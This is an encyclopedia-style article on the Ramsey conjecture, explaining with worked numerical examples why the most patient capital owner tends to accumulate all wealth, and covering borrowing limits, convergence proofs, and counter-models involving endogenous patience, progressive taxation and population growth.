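# Selection for patience: why the least impatient agent tends to end up owning most of the capital

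## Discount rates, interest rates and who ends up with the capital

Selection for patience is the tendency of wealth to collect, over the long run, in the hands of whoever gives most weight to the future. Owners who are more willing to put off consumption reinvest more, and they can then reinvest the return on that as well. In the simplest models of economic growth, this continues until the most patient owner holds all the capital. Economists call that claim the Ramsey conjecture, after the Cambridge mathematician and philosopher Frank Ramsey, who raised a version of it on the last page of *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (1928).

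An owner here can be a person, a family whose members leave everything to their heirs, a university endowment, an investment fund or, in principle, a machine that holds assets and controls how they are spent. Economists call all of these "agents". Capital is the stock of things used to produce other things, such as looms, buildings and power stations. The basic argument does not depend on what an agent wants its capital for, because a miser and a cathedral repair fund with the same timetable for spending will have the same financial history.

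### Discounting and curvature

An agent's discount rate, ρ, is the yearly rate at which it marks down its own future wellbeing simply because it comes later. At 2% a year, a pleasure 35 years away counts for about half as much as the same pleasure today; at 4%, a pleasure only 17 years away does. The discount factor, β, expresses the same thing as a yearly multiplier, which is about 0.98 for a discount rate of 2% and about 0.96 for 4%. Calling an agent patient means only that its discount rate is low. A patient agent may be generous or grasping, and it may or may not be acquisitive, meaning that it always has a use for more resources.

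Ramsey pointed out that discounting wellbeing differs from discounting money. Someone who can borrow and lend freely at 5% will value £100 now and £105 in a year equally, since he can always exchange one for the other. Everyone with access to the same market therefore discounts money at the market rate. They may still differ widely in how they discount wellbeing, and the rest of the argument depends on that difference. Ramsey thought it "ethically indefensible" for a nation to discount the enjoyments of later generations when it decides how much to save. The selection argument applies whether or not he was right, because it concerns only what happens to the wealth of agents who do discount.

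Agents also differ in curvature, γ, which measures how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as consumption rises. Doubling an agent's consumption halves the value of its next pound if γ = 1 and cuts it to a quarter if γ = 2. An agent with high curvature gains little from consuming more in one year if it must consume much less in another, so it prefers to keep its consumption even.

### The Ramsey rule

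The last ingredient is the interest rate, r, the yearly return on owning capital after allowing for wear and tear. Consider an agent with a pound that it could spend today. If it waits a year it will have 1 + r pounds, but it values whatever those pounds buy at a discount of ρ. When r is greater than ρ, waiting is the better bargain, and the agent does well to move some spending from this year to next. It cannot go on moving spending for ever, because of curvature: this year's consumption becomes scarcer and more precious, next year's more plentiful and less so. The agent has got the balance right when the value of an additional pound falls by exactly r − ρ a year. Consumption that grows at a yearly rate g lowers that value by γg a year. So γg = r − ρ, or

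growth of consumption = (r − ρ)/γ

This is the Ramsey rule, which Ramsey stated in terms of the falling value of an additional pound. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* (2019) derives the modern form.

The rule explains who saves. An agent whose discount rate is below the interest rate wants its consumption to rise over time, so it saves now and builds up wealth. An agent whose discount rate is above the interest rate wants its consumption to fall over time, so it spends more than its income at the start and its wealth runs down. In Ramsey's account, this second agent uses up its capital, then borrows as much as anyone will lend, and ends up with just enough income after interest to stay alive.

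The rule determines how fast consumption grows but not its starting level, so infinitely many spending plans satisfy it, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows. Most of them are foolish because they either exhaust the fortune at a definite date or pile up wealth that the agent never spends. Ruling out both kinds leaves one plan. When the return is constant and the agent has no wages, the fortune on that plan grows at the same rate as consumption, (r − ρ)/γ.

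### Two fortunes at a fixed interest rate

Suppose two owners each start with £1 million and live entirely on the return, which stays at 5% a year for ever. One has a discount rate of 2% and the other 4%. Both have γ = 1, so each owner spends a fraction of its fortune every year equal to its discount rate.

| | Discount rate 2% | Discount rate 4% |
|---|---|---|
| Starting fortune | £1 million | £1 million |
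| Income in the first year | £50,000 | £50,000 |
| Spending in the first year | £20,000 | £40,000 |
| Share of income saved | 60% | 20% |
| Yearly growth of the fortune | 3% | 1% |
| Fortune after a century | about £20 million | about £2.7 million |
| Share of the combined wealth | 88% | 12% |

The impatient owner has not made a mistake. At first it spends twice as much a year as the patient owner, whose spending takes about 35 years to catch up. The impatient owner's fortune nearly triples over the century, but its share of the capital keeps shrinking towards zero for as long as the arrangement lasts. A larger starting fortune would delay this but not prevent it.

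The interest rate raises both growth rates equally, so it doesn't affect the gap between them. That gap is the difference in discount rates divided by the curvature γ, here two percentage points a year. If both owners had γ = 2, the gap would be one point, and the shares after a century would be about 73 to 27.

Differences in curvature between owners can change who wins as well as slow the process, so at a fixed interest rate the most patient owner is sure to win only if the owners are otherwise alike. The encyclopedia entry calculates the saving rates implied at a 5% return by the values of ρ and γ that three economists used in their studies of climate change. Cline used a discount rate of zero and a curvature of 1.5, which gives a saving rate of 67% and growth of 3.3% a year. Stern used a discount rate of 0.1% and a curvature of 1, which gives 98% and 4.9%. These values were proposals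 about how a society should treat its descendants, not descriptions of rival investors. But if two investors had these parameters and both earned a fixed 5%, the slightly less patient one would outgrow the other.

### Why the interest rate does not stay put

A fixed interest rate is a reasonable assumption for one small owner in a large economy, who saves too little to affect the rate, but it cannot hold for an owner who ends up with most of the wealth. A weaver with one loom gains a good deal from a second, but a tenth would mostly sit idle. As savers add capital to an economy whose workforce does not grow to match, each addition yields less than the one before, and the return on all capital falls.

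In such an economy, other people do the work and live on their wages. The return starts at 5% and both owners' fortunes grow, as before. Their saving lowers the return to 4%, where the impatient owner has no reason to save more and its fortune stops growing. The patient owner's fortune is still growing by 2% a year, so the return keeps falling, and once it is below 4% the impatient owner begins to live off its capital. The return settles at 2%, the patient owner's discount rate, and the patient owner then spends exactly what it earns. Any wealth the impatient owner has left shrinks by 2% a year.

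In a steady state, capital, prices and every agent's holdings have stopped changing. Anyone who owns capital in a steady state must have a discount rate equal to the interest rate, or they would still be adding to their capital or running it down. If all the discount rates differ, the interest rate can equal only one of them. Hayashi (2019), in *Investment in time preference and long-run distribution*, compares two cases. At a constant interest rate, fortunes grow without limit if their owners' discount rates are below the interest rate and shrink toward zero if they are above it. If the interest rate falls as capital grows, the fortunes of all but the most patient household shrink toward zero. Curvature matters less in this second case than at a fixed rate. When consumption stops growing, the Ramsey rule reduces to r = ρ for any γ, so curvature affects how fast the economy reaches the steady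 state but not who owns the capital there.

Ramsey observed that the interest rate might take centuries to reach equilibrium, because a great deal cannot be saved in a short time. Until then, the existing amount of capital determines the rate, which can be far above every saver's discount rate.

Impatient households end up with no capital, but whether they can still consume depends on whether they can sell their future wages. Under a no-borrowing constraint, a household's wealth may not fall below zero, so an impatient household can spend all its savings but not next year's wages. It ends up living on what it earns. In complete markets, where agents can trade claims on every future date and event, the same household can sell decades of future wages. Because it is impatient, it does so, and eventually has nothing left to consume. Mitra and Sorger (2013), in *On Ramsey's conjecture*, credit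 the proof of the first outcome to Robert Becker and of the second to Truman Bewley, both in the early 1980s.

### Ramsey's remark of 1928

Ramsey reached his own version of this result in the last two pages of a paper that is mostly about how much of its income a nation should save. For most of the paper he treated the nation as a single agent. In those last pages he supposed instead that families in effect live for ever and discount the future at different rates, and he asked where the interest rate would settle. He also assumed that every individual could reach the greatest conceivable wellbeing, which he called bliss, on some finite income, and that nobody could survive below some much lower income.

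Under the Ramsey rule, a family whose discount rate is below the interest rate raises its consumption until it reaches bliss, and a family whose discount rate is above the interest rate cuts back until it reaches subsistence. Once society has settled, every family is therefore at one of these two levels, apart from the negligible few whose discount rate exactly equals the interest rate. Ramsey concluded that society would divide into two classes, "the thrifty" at bliss and "the improvident" at subsistence. The interest rate adjusts until the nation's income provides a bliss income for all of the thrifty and a subsistence income for everyone else, which determines the number of families in each class.

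This differs considerably from the conjecture that now carries his name. Ramsey allows for many thrifty families, which need not be equally patient. They can share the capital because each stops saving when it reaches bliss, even though the interest rate is still above its discount rate. If there were no bliss and every family always had a use for more, the thrifty would keep saving, and the interest rate would fall past one family's discount rate after another until only the most patient was left. The single owner in the modern conjecture must therefore be acquisitive as well as patient. Ramsey's argument also covers only a society already at rest. Mitra and Sorger note that later economists read his remark as a prediction about where an economy would go from any starting point, which is a stronger claim and needed its own proof.

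### The views in dispute

Many economists accept that the conjecture follows from its assumptions, so that if owners live forever and their discount rates differ permanently, the most patient end up with all the capital. Others hold that several owners can keep capital under more realistic assumptions, as in a model by Andolfatto and Redekop (1998), where some owners die in each period and leave their wealth to heirs whose discount rates are unrelated to their own. In research on financial markets, patience is one of several traits that determine whose wealth survives, and an investor with accurate beliefs can outlast a more patient one who is badly wrong about the odds. Evolutionary biologists offer a rival account based on surviving offspring instead of accumulated wealth, and conclude that natural selection favours moderate impatience. Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd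 Century*, expect automation to strengthen the economists' result, because capital that no longer needs human workers would keep its return as owners accumulate more of it.

AI systems might come to hold assets or control resources for themselves, and they might differ in their discount rates as people do. If so, would the most patient and acquisitive of them come to dominate the rest?

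## The view that the most patient household ends up with all the capital

Becker (1980), in *On the Long-Run Steady State in a Simple Dynamic Model of Equilibrium*, gave the first half of the proof that the modern conjecture needed. He showed that when households have different discount rates and cannot borrow, the only pattern of ownership that can last unchanged is one in which the most patient household owns all the capital and the rest live on their wages. Economists spent another three decades on the harder question of whether an economy that starts with a different pattern ever reaches this one, and found that the answer depends on how they represent time.

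### The steady state, step by step

The economy has a fixed number of households, which live forever, each supply one unit of labour, and together own all the capital. Firms hire the labour and rent the capital to make a single good, which people can either consume or turn into more capital. Because firms compete, they pay each worker what the last worker adds to output, and the rent on each machine is what the last machine adds.

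The proof also uses three further assumptions. The return on capital is very high when capital is scarce and falls steadily towards zero as capital accumulates. The value of another unit of consumption rises without limit as a household's consumption shrinks, so no household lets its consumption fall to zero if it can avoid it. Finally, one household, with discount rate ρ₁, is strictly more patient than all the others.

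Suppose the economy is in a steady state, so that every household's consumption is constant. By the Ramsey rule, any household with capital must then have a discount rate equal to r. A household with no capital can start saving but has nothing to run down, so constant consumption requires only that saving not be worthwhile, which means that r is no higher than its ρ. The interest rate therefore cannot be above any household's discount rate, and so it cannot be above ρ₁.

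Some household must own capital, because with no capital the return would be so high that every household would save. Any household that owns capital has a discount rate equal to r. If a less patient household owned any, r would be higher than ρ₁, which the previous step ruled out. So the most patient household owns all the capital, and r = ρ₁. Since the return falls steadily as capital grows, only one quantity of capital gives that return, and this quantity determines output and the wage.

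No household can do better by changing its plan. At r = ρ₁, the most patient household wants level consumption and has it. Every other household has a discount rate above r, so it would like to borrow and has no reason to save. The no-borrowing constraint prevents it from borrowing, so it spends its wage as it comes in.

The discount rates of the less patient households do not affect the steady state, which is the same whether the second-lowest rate is a hundredth of a percentage point above the lowest or ten times the lowest. If two households tied for most patient, any division of the capital between them would be a steady state, because each would be content to keep whatever it held.

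### Two households in numbers

Let output be K^0.3 × L^0.7, where K is capital and L is labour. With this formula, a common one in economics, 30% of output always goes to the owners of capital and 70% to workers. Each year, 5% of capital wears out. Two households have one unit of labour each and discount rates of 3% and 6%.

In the steady state the interest rate is 3%, so a unit of capital must earn 8% before depreciation. It earns 0.3 × (L/K)^0.7, and setting that equal to 0.08 gives about 6.6 units of capital per worker, or 13.2 in total. The wage is then about 1.23. The first household owns all 13.2 units and receives 3% of them, about 0.40, on top of its wage. It consumes about 1.63 a year, and the second household consumes about 1.23.

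The second household would choose to use up its capital even if it began with half the total, about 6.6 units. Suppose that its curvature was 1 and that wages and interest stayed at their steady-state levels, as they would if it were one household among thousands. Its income would be 1.43, but its best plan would be to spend 2.16 in the first year and reduce that by 3% a year. After a little under 19 years, its capital would be gone and its spending would have fallen to exactly its wage, so its spending would not drop suddenly when the capital ran out.

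So the household that owns all the wealth consumes only a third more than the one that owns none. The gap widens as households are added, because one household still owns the capital needed to equip every worker. With ten households, the owner holds 66 units and consumes about 3.2, which is 2.6 times as much as each of the others. The Gini coefficient, a common measure of inequality, is 0 when everyone has the same and approaches 1 when one person in a large population has everything. Among these ten households it would be 0.9 for wealth, the highest value possible for ten, and about 0.12 for consumption.

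In a large country the single owner would be vastly richer than any one worker. But the return on capital would pay for the same share of consumption whatever the country's size, about 14% in this example. Workers would get the rest as long as labour keeps its 70% of output, which it might not do under full automation.

The household that owns all the capital can consume less than the one that owns none. If the impatient household were twice as productive as the patient one, it would still end up with no capital, but it would consume about 2.5, while the owner would consume about 1.8. The owner's patience also benefits the people who own nothing. If the owner had a discount rate of 1% instead of 3%, it would build up about 50% more capital, and the wage would rise to about 1.40. The owner would consume slightly less, because the fall in the return would outweigh the growth in its holdings.

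### When the impatient can borrow

Much of that comfort comes from the no-borrowing constraint. Bewley (1982), in *An integration of equilibrium theory and turnpike theory*, instead studied an economy of immortal consumers with complete markets. The Ramsey rule then holds exactly for every household at every date. If both households in the example have a curvature of 1, the second household's consumption falls by 3% a year relative to the first's, whatever the interest rate. After a century, its relative consumption is a twentieth of its initial value.

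The impatient household borrows against its future wages, which at 3% interest are worth about 41 units today, three times the economy's entire capital stock. It spends the money early, and its descendants work to pay the creditor.

Economists describe the end of this process in two ways. According to Mitra and Sorger, Bewley's result is that every household but the most patient consumes nothing after some finite time. That can happen only if a household puts a finite value on its first unit of consumption, so that at some price it is willing to go without. If that value is unlimited, as Becker's successors usually assume, consumption shrinks towards zero but never reaches it. Neither version allows for a subsistence level of the kind Ramsey had in mind, and both assume that a contract signed today can bind a family's labour for ever.

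Real households can borrow, but only up to a limit. *Ramsey Equilibrium with Liberal Borrowing* (Becker, Borissov and Dubey, 2015) analyzes this intermediate case by letting each household borrow up to the present value of its next N periods of wages. In the steady state, every household except the most patient has borrowed as much as it can. Each period, it gives its wage to its creditor and borrows against the wage it will earn N periods later. It consumes only this new loan, which equals the wage multiplied by the most patient household's discount factor raised to the power N.

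Applied to the two households with yearly periods, that formula gives the following steady states.

| Years of wages a household can pledge | Debt of the impatient household | Its consumption | Consumption of the patient household |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.23 | 1.63 |
| 10 | 10.5 | 0.92 | 1.95 |
| 30 | 24.2 | 0.51 | 2.36 |
| 50 | 31.7 | 0.28 | 2.58 |
| 100 | 39.0 | 0.06 | 2.80 |

The capital stock is 13.2 in every row, and output and total consumption are also the same, so credit only changes who gets the output. When the impatient household can pledge thirty years of wages, the patient household's claims on it are worth nearly twice as much as the capital stock. In the ten-household economy, the same rule would raise the Gini coefficient for consumption from about 0.12 to about 0.58. Becker and colleagues see this as confirming the American economist Irving Fisher's 1930 argument that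 the loan market moves wealth from impatient people to patient ones.

Comparing steady states makes borrowing look worse for impatient households than they themselves would judge it to be. Each of them reached the bottom rows of the table by spending more than its wage for years, and at the prices it faced, it preferred that plan to never borrowing. The loss comes later in its life or falls on its heirs.

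### Whether the economy ever gets there

Becker's proof identifies the economy's only possible steady state. An economy might have a steady state and never settle into it, just as a frictionless pendulum never settles at the bottom of its swing. Later economists wanted to prove that, whatever the starting point, the most patient household owns all the capital from some date onward. They call this the turnpike property.

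Becker used discrete time, in which households make one decision per period and the capital they save in one period goes to work in the next. In 1987, he and Ciprian Foias proved that in this setting every household except the most patient must run out of capital infinitely often. This recurrence property is the only major result about the economy's path that economists have been able to prove in discrete time under the standard assumptions.

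The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that an impatient household held some capital at every date. The no-borrowing constraint would never bind, so its consumption would always follow the Ramsey rule. The interest rate cannot average more than ρ₁ over a long stretch, because the most patient household's consumption would then grow without limit in an economy of limited size. The impatient household's consumption would therefore fall towards zero. But its wage would not, because if capital became so scarce that the return exceeded even the highest discount rate, all the owners would save and the stock would recover. With a wage and savings, the household could do better by consuming more, so its plan cannot be optimal. Its capital must therefore reach zero at some date, and since the same argument applies from any later date, it must do so again and again.

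A household's capital can hit zero repeatedly without staying there. In an example by Michael Stern, reported in Becker's 2006 survey, every impatient household rebuilds its capital each time it reaches zero, so its holdings do not converge to zero. In *On Ramsey equilibrium*, Becker, Dubey and Mitra (2014) constructed an economy in which even the most patient household runs out of capital infinitely often. In other examples, by Becker and Foias and by Gerhard Sorger, the most patient household owns all the capital from some date on, but the total never settles. It may cycle regularly, move chaotically, or jump in response to random signals that matter only because everyone expects them to.

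Becker, Borissov and Dubey constructed a numerical example of such a cycle, in which households can pledge two periods of wages. Capital alternates between about 0.94 and 1.13 units. When it is scarce, each unit returns eight units and the wage bill is 2. When it is abundant, each unit returns half a unit and the wage bill is 9.5. The extra 20% of capital raises output by only about 6%, but almost all of the output then goes to workers, and the owner's income falls by nearly half. The owner therefore saves less, capital becomes scarce again, and the return rises.

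That cycle requires an unusual economy. The owner's consumption differs by just over 2% between the two kinds of period, but another unit of consumption must be worth four times as much to the owner in the leaner one. This implies a utility curvature of about 60, whereas economists normally use 1 or 2. The owner values the next period's wellbeing at half of this one's, so if its discount rate were 3% a year, a period would last about 23 years. The impatient households, if their curvature is 1, must value the next period at less than 3% of the present one. The example shows that neither the turnpike property nor the standard assumptions guarantee that the economy settles, but it gives little reason to expect such cycles in practice.

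Becker and Foias showed that the turnpike property holds if total income from capital always rises when capital does. That income falls if 1% more capital lowers what each unit earns by more than 1%, and in the cycle the drop is much larger. Becker, Dubey and Mitra later proved the same conclusion under a weaker condition, that more capital always raises the largest income any one household could have. The economy with output K^0.3 × L^0.7 meets both conditions, because capital owners always receive 30% of output, which rises with capital. The strong form of the conjecture is therefore true for that economy without borrowing, even in discrete time.

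Whether capital converges to its steady state can depend on how much households can borrow. Borissov and Dubey found that it converges when households can pledge only the next period's wage. The cycle above appears once they can pledge the next two periods' wages.

### The proof in continuous time

Ramsey wrote in continuous time, where households adjust their spending at every instant. Mitra and Sorger returned Becker's economy to continuous time, kept the no-borrowing constraint, and proved five theorems using only the standard assumptions.

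The first result, Becker's, is that there is exactly one steady state with a positive amount of capital, and in it the most patient household owns everything. The second is that every possible path of the economy has the turnpike property, meaning that after some finite date no other household ever holds capital again. The third is that capital, wages, the interest rate and each household's consumption all converge to their steady-state values from any starting point, which rules out cycles and chaos. The fourth is that, from some date on, capital either stays at or above its steady-state level and never rises, or stays at or below it. The fifth is about waste and comes after the reasoning behind the other four.

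The argument depends on showing that total capital can never peak while it is above its steady-state level. Suppose it did. At the peak, the interest rate is below every household's discount rate, so each household that owns capital is cutting its consumption. Households without capital spend their wages, which move with capital and so are also at a peak and cannot rise in the next instant. Total consumption is therefore about to fall, while output is momentarily flat because capital is neither rising nor falling. The output no longer consumed goes into new capital, so capital must rise just after its peak, which is a contradiction.

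This argument fails in discrete time because it relies on output and incomes being momentarily constant. Capital can go from well below the steady state in one period to well above it in the next without passing through the levels between. Output, wages and the owner's income jump with it, so the fall in consumption no longer determines the outcome on its own. The conditions on capital income repair the argument by limiting how much those jumps can change the amount a household is able to save.

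Since capital cannot peak above the steady state, it cannot keep crossing that level forever, and Mitra and Sorger show that it converges. Wages and the interest rate then converge too. From some date on, an impatient household with no capital never starts saving. To start, it would have to consume less than its wage. Its consumption would then keep falling, because the interest rate is below its discount rate, while the wage stayed nearly constant. Its capital would therefore grow and never return to zero, which contradicts the recurrence property that also holds in continuous time.

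By the fifth theorem, every path is efficient, in the sense that no other use of the same resources would give at least as much total consumption at every date and more at some. A path is inefficient when the economy maintains more capital than it can ever put to good use. Mitra and Sorger rule this out using the fact that the interest rate in this economy settles in the long run at ρ₁, which is above zero. In discrete time, Becker and Mitra (2012) showed in *Efficient Ramsey Equilibria* that a path is efficient if the most patient household eventually owns everything, but that some paths without that property are inefficient. Households on an efficient path may still be able to gain from trading with each other. In the two-household example, a loan at 4% would benefit both a lender who discounts at 3% and a borrower who discounts at 6%, but the no-borrowing constraint forbids it.

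Mitra and Sorger decline to call continuous time more realistic than discrete time, and they warn against explanations that ignore how a model treats time. The two versions have the same steady state, and in both the most patient household ends up with all the capital in any economy where capital income rises with the capital stock. Their conclusions differ only where it does not. Even there, the discrete version is least convincing when one period represents a generation, because people revise their spending far more often than that.

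### What the proof assumes

The theorems assume that each household lives forever with a constant discount rate, and that the most patient household's rate is strictly the lowest. The gap can be arbitrarily small, because the theorems concern what happens eventually and set no limit on how long it takes. If the household is a family, every generation must leave its estate to heirs who are exactly as patient as their parents.

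Households also have perfect foresight, so they know every future wage and interest rate. Nobody falls ill or loses a job, so an impatient household never needs savings for a bad year. If households faced these risks, even quite impatient people would have a reason to hold some wealth. In other models that relax these assumptions, several owners can keep capital.

Price-taking households believe that their own saving does not affect the interest rate, which is a strange belief for a household that owns all the capital. In the ten-household example, an owner that took account of its effect on the interest rate could let the capital stock shrink from 66 units to about 42. The return would rise to almost 6%, the point at which the others would begin to save. The owner's consumption would rise from 3.2 to about 3.6, and everyone else's wage would fall from 1.23 to about 1.08.

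Finally, the model assumes that property is secure and there are no taxes. One household owns all the capital forever, and the others live on their wages alone and never vote, strike or legislate to take a share of it.

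## The view that several owners can keep capital

Becker's proof relies on an owner's discount rate being equal to the interest rate in a steady state. Only the most patient household can satisfy this equation. But Hayashi points out that, in reality, many households with different attitudes to the future evidently keep some wealth. The long run may not have arrived yet, but many economists think that the equation is too simple and that several owners can satisfy a more realistic version of it at the same time.

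### Patience that changes with wealth

The proof assumes that each household's discount rate never changes. In 1968 the economist Hirofumi Uzawa proposed a model in which the rate depends on the household's current consumption. Epstein and Hynes (1983), in *The Rate of Time Preference and Dynamic Economic Analysis*, made it depend on an index of all the household's future consumption. They argued that economists like a constant rate because it makes models easy to solve, but that it severely limits what those models can explain.

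Suppose that households become less patient as they consume more. A household whose discount rate is below the interest rate saves, so its consumption rises, and its discount rate rises with it until it equals the interest rate and the household stops saving. If the household consumes more than this, its discount rate is above the interest rate, and it runs down its wealth until its consumption falls back to the same level. Each household therefore has its own steady level of consumption, and many households can be at their steady levels at the same time.

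In the two-household economy used to illustrate Becker's proof, suppose each household's discount rate rises by two percentage points for every unit it consumes in a year, starting from 1.1% for the first household and 1.3% for the second. The interest rate then settles at about 4% and the wage at 1.17. The first household consumes about 1.45 and owns 6.8 units of capital, while the second consumes about 1.35 and owns 4.3. If their discount rates were fixed 0.2 points apart, the first would own all the capital.

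The two households can share the capital only because their dispositions are similar. If the second had started from 1.8% instead of 1.3%, its resting point at a 4% return would be a consumption of 1.10, which is less than its wage. Under a no-borrowing constraint it would own nothing, as in Becker's economy. If it could borrow, it would go into debt until its consumption had fallen to 1.10, whereas the consumption of Bewley's impatient households slides towards zero.

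In 1984, Robert Lucas and Nancy Stokey also assumed increasing impatience. Andolfatto and Redekop describe what the Lucas and Stokey model implies for households with identical preferences and different starting fortunes. The poor households save and the rich ones spend until they all have the same wealth. Andolfatto and Redekop find this hard to believe, because they see no tendency for people to save less as they accumulate wealth. In 1993, Shi and Epstein offered a more plausible version, in which impatience depends on the standard of living a household has become used to. Overspending raises that standard, which makes the household less patient and eventually forces its consumption down again.

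Irving Fisher argued in 1930 that impatience falls with income, since putting off consumption is a greater sacrifice for someone who has little. Alcalá, Tohmé and Dabús (2016), in *Strategic Growth with Recursive Preferences*, judge that recent theory and experiments favour Fisher. If he was right, the mechanism works in reverse. A household slightly above its resting point becomes more patient, saves more and moves further above it, while a household slightly below becomes less patient, saves less and falls further below.

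In Hayashi's model of "patience capital", households can spend money on becoming more patient, most obviously through education, and this patience wears off if they stop. The rich gain more from this investment than the poor because they have a better future to look forward to. Each household has a level of patience and wealth at which it would stay put, but it reaches that point only if it starts exactly on a particular curve. Households above the curve invest in patience, save more and grow richer, while those below it stop investing, become less patient and eventually lose their wealth. Hayashi also shows that a household may swing between the two groups, by a wider margin each time.

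Decreasing impatience breaks the same step of Becker's proof as increasing impatience does, but it brings back extreme inequality. Two households with the same capacity for patience can end up in different classes because one began with a little more money. Wealth and patience therefore increase each other. Several households can start above the curve, and all of them prosper if the interest rate is constant. Hayashi extends the result to economies where the return on capital falls slightly as capital accumulates. The theorem does not show whether the upper class would still include several households or shrink to one if returns fell steeply.

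Hayashi is uneasy about the outcome, even though it passes the usual tests. It is efficient, and if households begin with equal capital, none would prefer another's lifetime plan to its own. But nobody chooses the family or generation they are born into, so the heirs of a household that let its patience decay can fairly complain.

Borissov and co-authors reach a similar division without a change in patience itself. In their model, people envy those who consume more, and they give this envy extra weight in the present. Envy makes everyone behave more impatiently. After some finite date, the agents who started out richest own all the capital, and the rest are as deep in debt as lenders allow.

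### Progressive taxes

Becker's households all earn the same return on the last pound they save. An income tax whose rates rise with income changes this, because the tax office takes a larger part of a rich household's interest than of a poor one's. If τ is the tax rate on a household's last pound of income, it keeps (1 − τ)r on additional savings, and the Ramsey rule becomes

growth of consumption = ((1 − τ)r − ρ)/γ

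A household stops accumulating when its after-tax return equals its discount rate:

(1 − τ)r = ρ, or τ = 1 − ρ/r

At an interest rate of 5%, a household with a discount rate of 3% stops adding to its capital when its marginal tax rate reaches 40%, and a household with a discount rate of 4% stops at 20%. How much capital each then owns depends on the tax schedule and on its wages. Suppose the marginal rate rises by one percentage point for every £5,000 of income, and every household earns £50,000 in wages.

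| Discount rate | Marginal tax rate at which saving stops | Income at that point | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 40% | £200,000 | £3 million |
| 4% | 20% | £100,000 | £1 million |
| 4.5% | 10% | £50,000 | none |

Sarte (1997), in *Progressive taxation and income inequality in dynamic competitive equilibrium*, proved that an economy with progressive taxation can have a lasting distribution of income among households that differ in impatience. Sorger (2002), in *On the long-run distribution of capital in the Ramsey model*, found that under a progressive tax there are infinitely many steady states in which every household owns capital, as well as paths that never settle into any of them.

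The result depends on the marginal tax rate continuing to rise with income. A flat tax lowers every household's return in the same proportion and leaves the most patient household as the only owner. A schedule with a top rate, which most countries have, can do the same. Suppose that the marginal rate in the example stops rising at 30%, at an income of £150,000. The household with a discount rate of 3% still earns 3.5% after tax, so it goes on saving until the interest rate has fallen to about 4.3%, where 70% of the return equals its discount rate. By then the household with a discount rate of 4% would earn less than 3.9% after tax on even its first pound of savings, so it spends its capital until none is left.

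Li and Sarte (2001), in *Growth Effects of Progressive Taxes*, use a tax schedule whose rates have no ceiling. They tie each household's rate to its income relative to the average, so that general growth does not raise everyone's rate. In their economy, the return on capital does not fall as capital accumulates, and incomes grow for ever. Without the tax, households' fortunes would diverge, as they do at any fixed interest rate. With the tax, households move up or down the income scale until their fortunes all grow at the same rate g, which requires (1 − τ)r = ρ + γg for each household. If r is 5%, g is 1% and γ is 1, households with discount rates of 2% and 3% settle at marginal rates of 40% and 20% and keep constant shares of a growing total. Progressive taxation can therefore preserve shared ownership even when returns do not fall, which is when the threat to it is greatest.

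The tax condition fixes a household's total income, not its wealth. Carroll and Young (2009) show in *The Long Run Effects of Changes in Tax Progressivity* that a household's long-run income depends only on its discount rate, the interest rate and the tax schedule. Its productivity affects only how much of that income comes from work. In the example, a surgeon with a discount rate of 4% and a salary of £120,000 earns more than the £100,000 at which such a household stops saving, so she ends up with no capital, while an equally patient clerk keeps £1 million. Carroll and Young's other paper of that year, *The Stationary Distribution of Wealth under Progressive Taxation*, shows that if households differ only in productivity, those with high earnings have low income from capital. American data show the reverse, so differences in patience, or something like them, are still needed to explain the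 data.

Progressive taxes may not make wealth more equal. When Carroll and Young made the tax schedule more progressive while holding total revenue constant, income inequality generally fell but wealth inequality rose. This can happen because households can earn the same income from different mixes of work and capital. Sarte found that even income inequality can rise with progressivity. Progressive taxes do stop one household from owning all the capital, but their effect on inequality depends on the details of the tax schedule.

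### Newcomers who start with nothing

The proof assumes a fixed list of households. Bouché and Pakhnin (2025), in *Heterogeneous Patience, Population Growth, and Wealth Accumulation*, let the list grow. New households, which live for ever like the existing ones, keep arriving without capital, and the established households do not take them into account when deciding how much to save. The newcomers could be immigrants or young people who inherit nothing. Assuming that firms can substitute capital for labour and that each household's curvature is constant, Bouché and Pakhnin prove that the economy has just one steady state in terms of capital per person. It is either a "Ramsey conjecture equilibrium", in which only the most patient households own capital, or a "non-degenerate" one, in which some less patient households own capital as well.

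The proof infers constant fortunes from constant capital, but this step fails when new households enter. Capital per person can stay the same while every patient household grows richer, as long as enough newcomers arrive to bring the average down. The interest rate r therefore no longer has to fall to the lowest discount rate, ρ₁. If γ is 1, the total wealth of each of the most patient households, including its future wages, grows at r − ρ₁ a year. This must be slower than the population growth rate n, or wealth per person would keep rising, so r lies between ρ₁ and ρ₁ + n.

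A less patient household arrives with nothing and starts saving if r is above its discount rate. Which of the two forms occurs therefore depends on whether r is still above the second-lowest discount rate once the most patient households have supplied all the capital they want to. With γ at 1, r can stay above that rate only if the gap between the two discount rates is smaller than the population growth rate. If the population grows by 1% a year, households whose discount rates are within one percentage point of the lowest can also keep capital. If the population stops growing, they no longer can, and the modern conjecture applies again.

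With enough public debt, less patient households can own wealth too. Patient households must hold government bonds on top of the capital stock, and they will do so only for a higher return. Suppose the population in the earlier example grows by 1% a year, with half the households discounting at 3% and half at 3.3%. With no debt, the interest rate settles at about 3.25%, and the less patient half own nothing. Now suppose the government issues debt and uses a wage tax to pay the interest that new borrowing does not cover. When debt reaches about 80% of a year's output, the interest rate reaches 3.3%, and if debt rises further, the less patient households start to save. When debt is twice a year's output, they own about 8% of all wealth.

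Bouché and Pakhnin show that a tax on labour income or a subsidy to capital can also bring more people into ownership. A wage tax leaves patient people with less income to save from, which keeps capital scarce and its return high, while a subsidy raises the return that savers receive. The wage tax is politically odd because it broadens ownership by making workers poorer. An 8% share for half the population is still far from broad ownership, but it is enough to refute the strict form of the conjecture.

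In Andolfatto and Redekop's model, deaths keep any one household from owning everything, as new arrivals do here. A household with a yearly chance d of dying accumulates only if r is above roughly ρ + d. When the accumulators die, their heirs, who are on average less patient, spend what they inherit. Patient people are still richer on average, although in the short run much depends on inheritance. Andolfatto and Redekop believe they could reproduce any distribution of wealth by choosing a suitable distribution of patience, which makes the model flexible but hard to refute.

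### Saving for reasons other than patience

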